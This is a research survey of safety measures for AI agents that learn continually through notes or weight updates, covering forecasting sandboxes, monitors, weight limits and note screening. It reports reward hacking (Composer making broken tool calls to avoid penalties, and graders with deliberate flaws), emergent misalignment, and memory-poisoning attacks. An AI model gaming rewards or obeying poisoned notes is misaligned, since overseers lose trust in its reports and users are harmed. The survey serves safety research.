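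Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that evaluators should try to forecast how learning systems will change, instead of testing every learner after every change. Evaluators would map the behaviours a system could end up with and how likely each one is, and predict where a particular deployed copy is heading. The map matters most for ordinary use, because it shows how often normal work leads to bad behaviour. Against attackers, the predictions for individual copies matter most, because they can give evaluators early warning that the current run of requests is steering a copy towards bad behaviour.

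### What to forecast

Evaluators should forecast an agent's behavioural profile, which covers its capabilities and propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers describe people by fairly stable traits because nobody could work from a person's whole history and genes. The profile excludes particular facts the agent has stored, such as a password, as well as its tools and permissions. Two copies with the same profile can therefore pose very different levels of danger if only one can make payments.

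Some evidence suggests that agents have traits worth measuring. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). It found stable differences between models after allowing for the task and the harness. But an agent that learns through notes keeps the same model, and notes may change different traits from the ones that best distinguish models.

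### A tutor in the sandbox

Suppose a company plans to release a maths tutor that keeps notes on what works. Evaluators care about one capability, finding the mistake in a pupil's working, and one propensity, giving away the answer when a pupil asks for it. At release the tutor finds 80% of mistakes and gives away 5% of answers. (All the numbers for the tutor are invented.)

The evaluators have 200 copies of the tutor teach 60 lessons each in what Pacchiardi and colleagues call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. The evaluators write some of the lessons themselves, including a series in which an attacker poses as a pupil. In others, a model plays the pupil and reacts to the tutor, so a pupil who got an answer last time asks for another. In the rest, the tutor chooses what happens next, such as which topic to set, which partly determines what it will learn from.

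After each lesson the tutor gets feedback. A program can check the pupil's final answer, the simulated pupil can give a rating, or the tutor can review its own work. The tutor then updates its notes exactly as it would after release. If the released product will also train the tutor's weights, the sandbox has to include that training.

Every ten lessons, the evaluators suspend learning and give each copy the same tests. The copy then carries on from where it was, with no memory of being tested. Including the test before the first lesson, this produces seven profiles per copy, or 1,400 in all. One copy's rate of giving away answers might go like this:

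| Lessons taught | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers given away | 5% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 21% | 38% | 41% |

Shortly before lesson 30, the tutor might have written in its notes that pupils give higher ratings when it saves them time. As with a regression suite, the results could be misleading if the tutor recognises the sandbox and behaves differently there.

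### Training a monitor on the results

Each stretch of a path is a training example for a predictive monitor. Let $z_n$ be the tutor's state after $n$ lessons, $x_{n+1}, \dots, x_{n+h}$ the next $h$ lessons and $b_{n+h}$ the profile at the end of them. The monitor learns to estimate

$$\Pr(b_{n+h} \mid z_n,\, x_{n+1}, \dots, x_{n+h}).$$

In one example from the copy in the table, the monitor is given the copy's notes at lesson 30 and the next ten lessons, and has to predict the 21% measured at lesson 40. In a harder example, it is given the same notes and the next 30 lessons, and has to predict the 41% measured at the end. The 200 copies provide 1,200 examples with a ten-lesson forecast and 800 with a 30-lesson forecast. Many of these examples overlap, so the evaluators should test the monitor on copies that were left out of its training entirely.

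After release, the monitor might read a real tutor's notes and estimate a 30% chance that, ten lessons from now, the tutor will be giving away more than a fifth of answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues want these forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the copies given this forecast should end up giving away that many. They also want the monitor to flag paths that are becoming harder to predict.

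The monitor's forecast depends on lessons that haven't happened yet. The developer could make forecasts for several plausible futures, such as exam season or a run of pupils in a hurry. The problem is smaller if the tutor learns in nightly batches, because the developer already has the day's lessons and can forecast their effect before the tutor learns from them.

### A forecast within one context window

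The existing example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues put up to 128 questions in a model's context window, each with the answer that a certain character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, would give. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. In some runs they also used activation steering, which pushes the model towards the character by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity.

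Their forecast treats each example as a piece of evidence that the model should play the character. If $p$ is the probability of an answer in character, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the strength of the steering, then

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial inclination, $a$ is the effect of steering, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly further examples add less. The model becomes more likely than not to answer in character at

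$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With no steering and invented values of $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability is 2% with no examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 64 and 73% after 100. If the initial inclination $b$ were $-3.5$, the probability would reach 50% after 49 examples.

The predictions were very accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, averaged over five characters, was 0.98 on data that Bigelow and colleagues had held back. For the tipping points it was 0.97, and on two other small models it was 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also fitted a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which needed only a few examples to start playing the character.

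But this was an easier task than forecasting the tutor. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fitting. They didn't fit it to the first 30 examples in a conversation and then predict the effect of the next 98. Every example in the main tests also pushed the model in the same direction, whereas a tutor's pupils want different things. The formula also fits average behaviour better than individual answers. The result is still a useful warning that steadily accumulating evidence can change behaviour suddenly.

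### Why forecasts might fail

Two tutors might start with almost identical notes. One gets five stars for a quick lesson and the other gets four, so only one of them writes a note about speed. That note changes its next lesson, which changes the next rating, and after 40 lessons the tutors have little in common. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows after $h$ steps to about

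$$\delta_h \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda h},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. This is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain range even though scientists understand the equations well. If differences between tutors doubled every five lessons, an error of 1% in measuring the starting state would grow to 32% after 25 lessons. Measuring the start ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 17 lessons.

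Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible whether an agent learns in context, through notes or through weight updates, but they don't demonstrate it in any of the three cases.

The system might also have several stable end states, known as attractors. For example, an AI tutor might settle into giving hints and keep the pupils who like them, or it might settle into giving answers and have that habit reinforced by high ratings from pupils in a hurry. A sandbox with only patient pupils would never reveal the second outcome. Chance events can move an agent out of such a state, but users' reactions can make it harder to leave. A system can have several end states without being chaotic, and vice versa.

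A single tutor that settles into giving answers proves that this end state exists. One pair of nearly identical copies can reveal sensitivity to small differences if they diverge, although evaluators would have to repeat the runs to rule out chance. No finite number of good runs proves that either problem is absent, because an untried sequence of lessons could still produce it.

Evaluators can still estimate an upper limit on how common bad outcomes are. If all 200 tutors end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of tutors would end badly after lessons of the same kind. With a million users, however, that could still mean about 15,000 tutors ending badly, and the estimate doesn't cover the different kinds of lessons an attacker would use.

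### Designs that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to build learners that evaluators can predict. One is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience. If $U$ is the update rule, then for any two states $z$ and $z'$,

$$\|U(z,x)-U(z',x)\| \le k\,\|z-z'\| \quad \text{with } k<1.$$

With $k=0.9$, at most 35% of an initial difference remains after ten shared experiences, and at most 12% after 20. But the difference might be a useful lesson that only one copy had learned. A contractive tutor would gradually lose that lesson unless later experience repeated it, so some of its predictability would come from forgetting.

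Developers can also choose what an agent seeks out when nobody tells it what to do. A curious agent explores more, which helps evaluators find hidden end states in a sandbox but makes small differences have a larger effect on where the agent ends up. An agent that avoids surprises is steadier, but it could get stuck in a bad habit.

Gated adaptation stops an agent from learning past the point where forecasts are reliable. If forecasts for the tutor hold up for 20 lessons, it stops learning after 20 until someone has tested it. An automatic pause, or circuit-breaker, stops or reverses learning when the monitor finds that a copy has become unpredictable or is heading for unexplored territory. The pause would never trigger if the monitor were confident but wrong. A fixed limit on lessons is cruder, but it still works in that case.

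Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody can know without collecting evidence whether a general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple end states, though some critics might say that none can. That is fair, but by their own argument the evidence could prove a design unpredictable but never predictable, so developers would have to settle for limits like the 1.5% above.

Evaluators already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what they could become, but those tests don't take into account what a deployed copy has experienced. Evaluators also can't simply copy older research on online learning, which tests a system fully after each step, because the systems in that research learn a few well-defined tasks.

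Their answer is less convincing for agents that users build themselves from a company's model. They say, correctly, that their proposal is compatible with studying such agents, but testing the company's own tutor in a sandbox would reveal little about an agent someone else designed.

### What researchers have built since

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to the sandbox so far. Its agents trade in simulated markets and save memories or skills while the model stays fixed. The benchmark has 1,800 sequences of five learning episodes each, and the researchers test a read-only copy of the saved material before the first episode and after every episode.

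In one test, agents learned a skill and then three unrelated ones. Agents using a method called SkillOpt got worse at the original skill on 20.8% of paths. A comparison agent that saved nothing got worse on 23.6%, but these declines were noise, since it had learned nothing that it could forget. SkillOpt's declines were nearly twice as large. A monitor trained on such measurements would have difficulty distinguishing a real decline from noise.

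Lin and colleagues also tried accepting an update only if it passed checks for improvement and regression. This cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but agents then missed better options 16.5% of the time. With or without the checks, tests run before an update agreed with later results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. So even predicting the effect of one update was hard, and the checks helped mainly by letting fewer updates through.

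That benchmark measures only capabilities. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests propensities, using 48 sequences of ordinary personal-assistant tasks followed by safety tests with learning switched off. The researchers also ran a non-learning copy of each agent for comparison. With all three models tested, the learning agents had safety failures that the non-learning copies avoided, although learning usually helped agents complete more tasks. The researchers searched for sequences that would cause such failures and chose safety tests that the non-learning agent passed, so the results show that harmless-looking work can lead to bad outcomes, but not how often it does. Chen and colleagues say that measuring the frequency would require an ordinary stream of work, fixed safety tests and a record of rejected updates.

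Das and colleagues also note that the same task can lead an agent to save a harmful rule in one run, a different rule in another and nothing in a third. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs, as they do when weights change. *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares self-driving software with its starting version over a series of weight updates, and repeats the training with different random choices to separate the effect of update order from chance. *ANCHOR* (2026) tracks the safety scores of a small coding model while it trains itself, with and without an outside supervisor.

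None of these projects forecasts a profile several updates ahead. Contractive updates and forecast-driven pauses also seem untested on language model agents. Researchers could make an inexpensive first attempt at forecasting by giving a monitor the results of the 1,800 trading sequences up to the third update and testing how well it predicts the results after the fifth. The monitor would have to predict better than assuming that nothing changes. OpenAI's replay of old conversations failed to beat that baseline overall for GPT-5.4.

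### How much carries over to another design?

The sandbox procedure is the same whether an agent learns through notes or through weight updates. Evaluators need to copy the agent, give the copy experiences and switch off its learning during tests. The procedure therefore holds up across designs about as well as a regression suite does, and both fail when an agent's learning never pauses.

The data carry over much less well. A monitor trained to read a tutor's notes will have nothing to read if the next version stores what it learns in its weights. Even a new model with the same kind of memory could behave differently. When Lin and colleagues gave one method's saved skills to other models, the benchmark score rose by 1.96 points for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights but by only 0.03 for one with 9 billion. Results also depend on the task. The small Llama model that got worse at scheduling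 in Henry's experiment got 16 percentage points better at coding with the same training method, again in a single run.

The simulated pupils, the tests and the software that runs them could therefore still be used after a change of design. The monitor would probably need new paths to learn from. A monitor that used only past test scores would be easier to transfer to a new design, because every design produces those scores. But for the tutor in the table, the scores had barely changed by lesson 30, when the note that explained the later rise could already be read.

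## Which preparations depend on weight updates, and which on external memory?

A developer who read the maths tutor's note about saving pupils time could have deleted it. If the tutor had learned the same lesson through its weights, there would have been no note to delete, but the developer could have limited how much training changed the weights. Tools that limit or repair weight changes are useful only if agents learn through weight updates, and tools that screen or edit notes need readable external memory. Some tools that seem tied to one design also work with the other. Comparing a model's internal activity, for example, can detect the effects of a note as well as those of training.

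### Limiting how the weights can change

A developer could stop training once the weights have moved a certain distance from the release snapshot. But distance is a poor guide to harm, because a model is far more sensitive to some changes than to others. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study how a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, affects the average log probability that the model gives to safe answers. The fall is roughly

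$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive those answers are to movement in each direction. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 in the sensitive direction costs 0.5, while a step of 1 in the other costs 0.005. The longer step does a hundredth of the harm.

A penalty for diverging from the release snapshot's answers avoids some of this problem. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. After training on subtly harmful legal advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of unrelated questions without the penalty and 2.2% with it.

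The penalty also stopped the model from learning some harmless things. In one task, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean division. With ordinary training the model learned to solve 30% to 38% of these problems, but with the penalty it never solved more than 1%. The penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen, so its effect seems to depend on how far the new task contradicts what the model learned before. It could hinder an agent that has to learn a company's odd conventions more than one that only has to learn new facts.

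A more selective limit blocks movement only in the directions that matter for safety. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, find those directions by measuring which changes to an adapter would most affect 500 example answers, some of them refusals. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the sensitivity. If $g$ is the change that training would make and the columns of $V$ are the sensitive directions, SafeAnchor starts from

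$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g.$$

If $g$ is $(3, 4)$ and only the first direction is sensitive, the result is $(0, 4)$. The full method allows part of the blocked change in layers that matter less for safety. It also recalculates the sensitive directions after each new subject, penalises changed answers to the safety examples, and adds a short round of safety training if refusals fall by more than 5%.

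Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. The table shows a safety score out of 100 that combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Training method | At release | After three subjects | After five subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary adapter training | 91.4 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 64.8 | 50.9 |
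| Best competing method | 91.4 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

After three subjects, SafeAnchor's average score on the subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training, but the model still lost about two points of safety per subject. If the decline continued at that rate, its safety score would be about 52 after 20 subjects. Guo and colleagues also warn that a long series of updates might use up the harmless directions, although they saw no sign of this after five. They tested only two models, both small and released in 2023.

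Springer and colleagues raise a theoretical objection to directional limits. Training that avoids the sensitive directions at first can still curve into them, because the best next step changes as the weights move. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by at least 16. The result applies to early training and assumes an idealised starting model.

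SafeAnchor filters every step, which should largely prevent movement along the directions it has identified. But other directions can become sensitive as the rest of the model changes. When Guo and colleagues stopped recalculating the directions between subjects, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2, which is consistent with this.

These limits do nothing for an agent that learns only through notes, because its weights don't change. The nearest equivalent would limit how much the notes can change an answer. The developer could run the model with and without its notes, and let the version without them finish the answer once the two outputs differ by a set amount. The same method would work for an agent that learns through weight updates, with a frozen copy as the second version. It requires running two versions of the model, it would block good lessons as readily as bad ones, and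 it appears to be untested.

### Safety training that survives more training

Developers can also try to prepare a model before release so that later training does less damage. One method, Vaccine, trains the model to be less affected by small disturbances to its internal activity. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a model prepared this way scored 58.9 after ordinary training on three subjects, compared with 43.6 for an unprepared one. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type were largely unsuccessful. Many of those attacks were deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, so a company's own updates should do less damage. Even so, the Vaccine model's score fell by a third over the three subjects.

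Character training may be a sturdier starting point. It trains a model to have general traits, such as honesty, instead of teaching it how to handle particular requests. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this with three open models and 11 personas, using written principles and the models' own reflections to generate training data. The resulting traits were more robust than those produced by prompting or by steering the models' internal activity, but surviving months of further training is a harder requirement.

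In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade and Zhou (2026) trained models to recognise their own writing before fine-tuning them on harmful data. Of the preventive methods they compared, only this one consistently reduced misalignment without making any measure worse. They also found that harmful fine-tuning reduced the models' ability to recognise their own writing to about chance. Testing that ability between updates might therefore be an easy way to get a warning sign, though the test would first need checking on harmless updates.

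Developers could also repeat some character training after every update. In Cursor's five-hour loop, it would fit naturally between producing the new weights and running the test suites, although Jackson and colleagues don't mention doing this. The closest evidence comes from experiments that mix safety examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues reduced misalignment by 94% on average by adding only 5% extra examples, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols. They chose examples that were likely under an aligned model and unlikely under deliberately misaligned models. Guo and colleagues used 10% general safety examples, which worked much less well. The two experiments measured different problems, but the choice of examples probably explains some of the gap.

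More repair doesn't always help much. In SafeAnchor, 200 steps of safety training recovered 2.7 points, and another 200 recovered only 0.2. Repairs can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that had learned from harmful data and then received common remedies, such as further safety training. Some showed no misalignment on standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. A developer that repairs its model every night should therefore include tests that closely resemble the work the agent has just learned from.

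A frozen model with notes doesn't need these repairs, but its original character training still matters because the same model will have to deal with a bad note. It isn't known whether training that helps a model withstand fine-tuning also helps it withstand misleading memories.

### Comparing the inside of the model

A regression suite compares what two versions do, but a developer can also compare their activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. To find one, researchers have a model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and instructions to be helpful, then subtract the average activations in one case from those in the other. If $e$ is the resulting vector, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations of two versions on the same prompts,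 then

$$s = \frac{e \cdot (h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}})}{\|e\|}$$

measures how far the update has moved the model towards the trait. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that checks on a model's internals could give early warning, since a safety mechanism might weaken well before the model starts failing tests.

Researchers have also compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what it learned. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference, even when the model processes unrelated text. When they added this difference back into the model as it wrote, it produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. The traces were weaker when the training data was more varied, so an update based on thousands of customers' conversations would probably be harder to read.

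These comparisons can miss important changes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can leave a model's internal representation of danger intact but break the link between that representation and refusal. A check that measured only the representation would pass a model that had stopped refusing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that training an adapter on insecure code moved a model with 32 billion weights towards a misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not. A developer who switched from adapters to full training would therefore have to recalibrate the check.

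Persona vectors can also help prevent a bad trait. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes using them to screen training data before the model learns from it. Another method adds the "evil" vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, so the weights don't have to move towards the trait to fit the data. Kaczér and colleagues found that this reduced misalignment by 96.6% on average, slightly more than their chosen safety examples did.

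The method failed badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with strong steering accuracy fell to 38%. This is a serious limitation for agents that learn from rewards, such as Composer. Pushing the model away from the trait can also backfire. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, perhaps because the weights moved further towards the trait to compensate. The experiment used a small model and only one training run per condition.

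Persona vectors measure a model's internal activity, not its weights, so the developer can also use them to compare a frozen model's activity with and without its notes. This should work even when people can't read the memory, as long as the developer can switch it off. How well the measurement would predict harm from a note is still untested.

### Screening and editing notes

If an agent's memory is readable, a developer can check each note before the agent uses it. Spark, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested, has several such checks. It saves nothing until a conversation has ended and feedback has arrived, which keeps out confident mistakes. An agent that knows only that it failed may record what to avoid but may not claim to know the right answer. One filter then rejects malicious notes, another rejects notes of little value, and a third step merges duplicates. All these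 checks run without human involvement. Tablan and colleagues measured how much the notes improved performance, but they did not measure how many harmful notes the first filter caught.

Screening seems to reduce harm without coming close to eliminating it. The program by Leshin and colleagues usually judged edits to skill files correctly. But even with explicit warnings, agents accepted some malicious tools in experiments by Shao and colleagues and saved some mistaken claims in experiments by Mao and colleagues.

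An attacker can also avoid the filter. Chen and colleagues distinguish attacks that spread an instruction over several turns from attacks hidden in the agent's workspace files, which a program that monitors conversations won't check. The developer therefore needs a second check when the agent reads a note. That check can also enforce any limits on what the note may authorise.

It is also harder to prove that a defence works than that an attack does. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack needs only one successful route, whereas a repair has to cover every place where the bad lesson could take effect again.

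People can correct text without starting over. A manager who finds the note "Pay urgent invoices at once" can change it to "Phone the supplier before paying urgent invoices" and leave the other notes alone. But Spark also writes general rules from groups of similar notes. If it had already written a rule about urgent requests, the manager would have to find and correct that too.

With weight updates, the developer can screen the conversations used for training but can't check in advance what the model will learn from them. Leaving out suspicious examples can also create a loophole. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. A developer who skips learning whenever a safety monitor objects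 could run into the same problem.

### Does the agent use its notes as written?

Readable notes are much less useful for oversight if they don't explain what the agent does. The developer can test whether they do by changing one note and keeping everything else the same. For example, if a note says that the agent may refund up to £50 without approval, the developer could send it requests for £35.

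| Change to the note | What should happen to the £35 requests |
|---|---|
| None | The agent approves nearly all of them |
| The limit becomes £20 | It approves almost none without asking |
| Another model rewords the note but keeps the £50 limit | It approves nearly all of them |
| The developer removes the note | It behaves like the release snapshot |

If the agent ignores the new limit, something else is driving its behaviour. If rewording alone changes the results a lot, the exact wording has an effect that a human reader wouldn't expect.

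Another test is to give the notes to a different model. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's notes, so much of the useful content was in a form that another model could use. But Tablan and colleagues cite research in which using another model's memory led to worse performance than using no memory, because the notes contained shortcuts that suited the model that wrote them. A failed transfer is therefore a reason to examine a note more closely, but it doesn't prove that the note has hidden content.

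An agent can also follow a note exactly and still do the wrong thing. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some limits on its behaviour. For example, "Refund up to £50 if the customer returns the item" might become "Refund up to £50". The developer has to compare the summary with its source to catch this.

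These tests don't work on an agent that learns through its weights, because there is no note to change. The closest substitute is to retrain the model without some of the data, which takes far more compute.

### Designs that mix text and weights

A company might keep lessons as text for a week and then train them into the weights, so that the agent no longer has to search for them. One way to do this is to train the model to answer without the notes as the frozen model answers with them. If $m$ is the set of notes, $x$ a request and $\theta_0$ the release weights, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of

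$$D\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid m, x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

over many requests, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The notes then record what the developer meant to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. Deleting a note no longer removes the lesson, so screening notes matters more than it would for ordinary text memory. But the developer can compare the trained model with the frozen model reading the notes, which isn't possible for an agent that learns only through weights. The comparison should include requests unrelated to the notes. A large gap would suggest that training had taught the model something beyond what the notes contain. This works only if the developer keeps the old notes after training.

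Many memory systems store each note as text and use a vector, a list of numbers, only to search for it, so people can still read and edit the notes. If the vectors are themselves the memory, as with learned prompt tokens, nobody can screen or edit the lessons directly. But if that memory is separate from the model, the developer can still save it, switch it off, and compare the agent's behaviour and activations with and without it. A separate memory therefore keeps many more safety tools usable than one merged into the weights.

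There can also be too much text to review. If 10,000 agents each save 40 notes a day and a person needs 20 seconds per note, reading a day's notes takes about 2,200 hours, the work of nearly 280 full-time reviewers. Notes can also be too vague. "Handle this supplier the usual way" is readable, but it doesn't tell a reviewer what the agent will do. A developer could measure this by showing reviewers a sample of notes, asking them to predict the agent's actions, and checking how often they are right. If they do little better than people who haven't seen the notes, the memory is opaque in practice.

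### How each preparation fares under four designs

In the table, "Keeps" means a preparation keeps most of its value, "Adapt" means it needs substantial changes, and "Fails" means it has little value left. Opaque memory means a separate store of vectors or a small memory module that the developer can switch off. Both designs that update weights learn in batches, so the developer can test between updates. An asterisk marks a verdict with some direct experimental support, mostly from small models. The other verdicts are judgements.

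| Preparation | Text memory | Opaque memory | Bounded weight updates | Unbounded weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Keeps: run it with real notes loaded | Keeps: needs only outputs | Keeps: test each batch | Adapt: new abilities need new tests |
| Provenance log | Keeps: source and lesson are readable | Adapt: shows the source only | Adapt: shows the source only | Adapt: causes build up over many updates |
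| Holding updates for checks | Keeps: notes can wait separately | Keeps: test a copy of the memory | Keeps: test a copy of the model | Adapt: slow drift needs longer trials |
| Restoring a snapshot | Keeps: copy back the files | Keeps: reload the memory | Keeps: reload the weights | Adapt: users may lose far more |
| Removing one lesson | Adapt: remove derived notes too* | Adapt: rebuild from an earlier copy | Adapt: retrain from an earlier copy* | Adapt: retrain from an earlier copy* |
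| Divergence from the release snapshot | Keeps: compare with and without notes | Keeps: compare with memory on and off | Keeps: compare the two models | Adapt: useful learning also raises it |
| Frozen judge | Keeps: can read the notes | Adapt: can't read the memory | Adapt: needs regular checks | Fails: the agent may outgrow it |
| Trajectory sandbox | Keeps: can reveal harmful paths* | Keeps: needs only outputs | Keeps: can include training | Adapt: needs much longer runs |
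| Predictive monitor | Keeps: notes offer early clues | Adapt: must rely on test scores | Adapt: needs new training paths | Fails: the agent may leave familiar territory |
| Limits on weight changes | Fails: weights don't move | Adapt: limit the memory's influence | Keeps: slows the loss of safety* | Fails: the design has no such limit |
| Training that resists fine-tuning | Fails: no fine-tuning to resist | Fails: the main weights stay fixed | Adapt: combine with update limits | Fails: later training wears it down* |
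| Repeated safety or character training | Fails: no weight changes to repair | Adapt: retrain the memory module | Keeps: can repair small losses* | Adapt: repairs only part of the damage* |
| Comparison of weights | Fails: weights are identical | Adapt: compare memory modules | Keeps: compare saved copies | Adapt: large changes are hard to interpret |
| Comparison of internal activity | Keeps: switch notes on and off | Keeps: switch memory on and off | Keeps: compare saved copies | Adapt: old directions may change meaning |
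| Screening and poisoning defences | Keeps: software can read each note* | Adapt: screen the source experience | Adapt: screen the training data | Adapt: harmless examples can add up |
| Human editing and deletion | Keeps: people can change one note | Fails: nothing readable to edit | Fails: nothing readable to edit | Fails: nothing readable to edit |
| Tests of how the agent uses memory | Keeps: change a note and compare | Adapt: can only switch memory off | Fails: no separate memory to change | Fails: no separate memory to change |

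## Should safety researchers try to influence which design is built?

Of the 17 preparations in the last table, 12 keep most of their value if agents learn through text memory, and none do if agents learn through unbounded weight updates. So as well as preparing for whichever design companies build, safety researchers could try to make text memory more common. The argument for this is reasonable, but there is little evidence that it would work, and promoting text memory could bring learning agents to market sooner. The most promising projects would still be useful if companies chose weight updates.

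### Getting the safer design adopted first

Differential development means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought people probably couldn't be stopped from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but the order in which technologies arrive may be easier to change. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) compare the approach to efforts to advance low-emission technologies. Cheap solar power, for example, gives people less reason to burn coal without banning it. The approach works only if people can tell in advance which technology is riskier and can change which one arrives first.

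Subramani and Arike argue in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026) that researchers may be able to change the order in which companies adopt memory designs, because the choice could be path-dependent, meaning that early decisions become harder to reverse. If companies start with text notes, they will write software designed for text, find ways for agents to share notes, and read the notes when something goes wrong. A company that later switched to weight updates would have to replace all of this, so the new method would need a bigger advantage to be worth adopting.

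Subramani and Arike compare this with chains of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A model could instead reason in internal numbers that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. They argue that neuralese now has to offer a larger gain in capability before companies would adopt it, because companies already rely on reading the reasoning. That may be true, but companies might also have kept readable reasoning because nobody has made neuralese work well enough. The comparison would be stronger if a company had turned down an unreadable method that clearly performed better.

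Switching costs are also more likely to delay a change than to prevent it. Suppose weight updates would earn a company an extra $4 million a year, and replacing its memory tools would cost $10 million. The company would need two and a half years to recover the cost, so it might wait. If the gain grew to $20 million a year, it would recover the cost in six months. A new competitor with no memory tools to replace wouldn't have this cost.

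Companies may choose whatever design performs best. Cursor already accepts opaque updates to Composer's weights for gains of 2% to 3% on its measures of user behaviour. The safety researchers surveyed in *Perspectives on continual learning* were generally sceptical of differential development. But Subramani and Arike don't expect one design to replace the other completely. They think some lessons will be more efficient to store as text and others as weights, and they want to increase the share that stays in text.

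### What makes a memory readable

Subramani and Arike name four aspects of memory that affect how easily people can oversee it.

| Aspect | Easier to oversee | Harder to oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The agent keeps notes in ordinary language | It keeps lists of numbers |
| Retrieval | People can see why the agent found a particular note | It searches in a way that people can't follow |
| Modularity | People can detach the memory from the model | The memory is part of the model |
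| Use | The agent mentions the note in its reasoning | The note affects its answer without any mention |

An agent can do well on some of these and badly on others. It might store a clear note about a supplier's new bank account, retrieve it while paying a different supplier, and never mention it. Someone who read only the notes would have no reason to suspect a problem.

They would like future agents to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such an agent would store its memories in ordinary language, reason in writing when it used them, and make a visible request to save a new one. People could edit any of these memories.

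### Learning by rewriting the instructions

Companies won't keep readable memory if it makes their agents much worse at the job, so one way to influence them is to improve text-based learning. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, study prompt optimisation, which improves a model's standing instructions and leaves its weights alone. They used GEPA, the method that Harrington and colleagues also tested. It works roughly as follows:

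1. The developer gives a model, called the executor, a first set of instructions.
2. The executor attempts many training examples, and a program or another model scores each answer.
3. A second model, the optimiser, reads the examples, answers and scores, then writes better instructions.
4. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that score best.

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether the instructions would reveal reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They built three tasks with deliberate flaws. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model scored well by following the hint. In the second, the model scored well by agreeing with users who described false or speculative beliefs, but only if the users' past chats showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the model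 built chains of words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticised its own work. The grader read this criticism, so admitting a mistake could lower the model's score.

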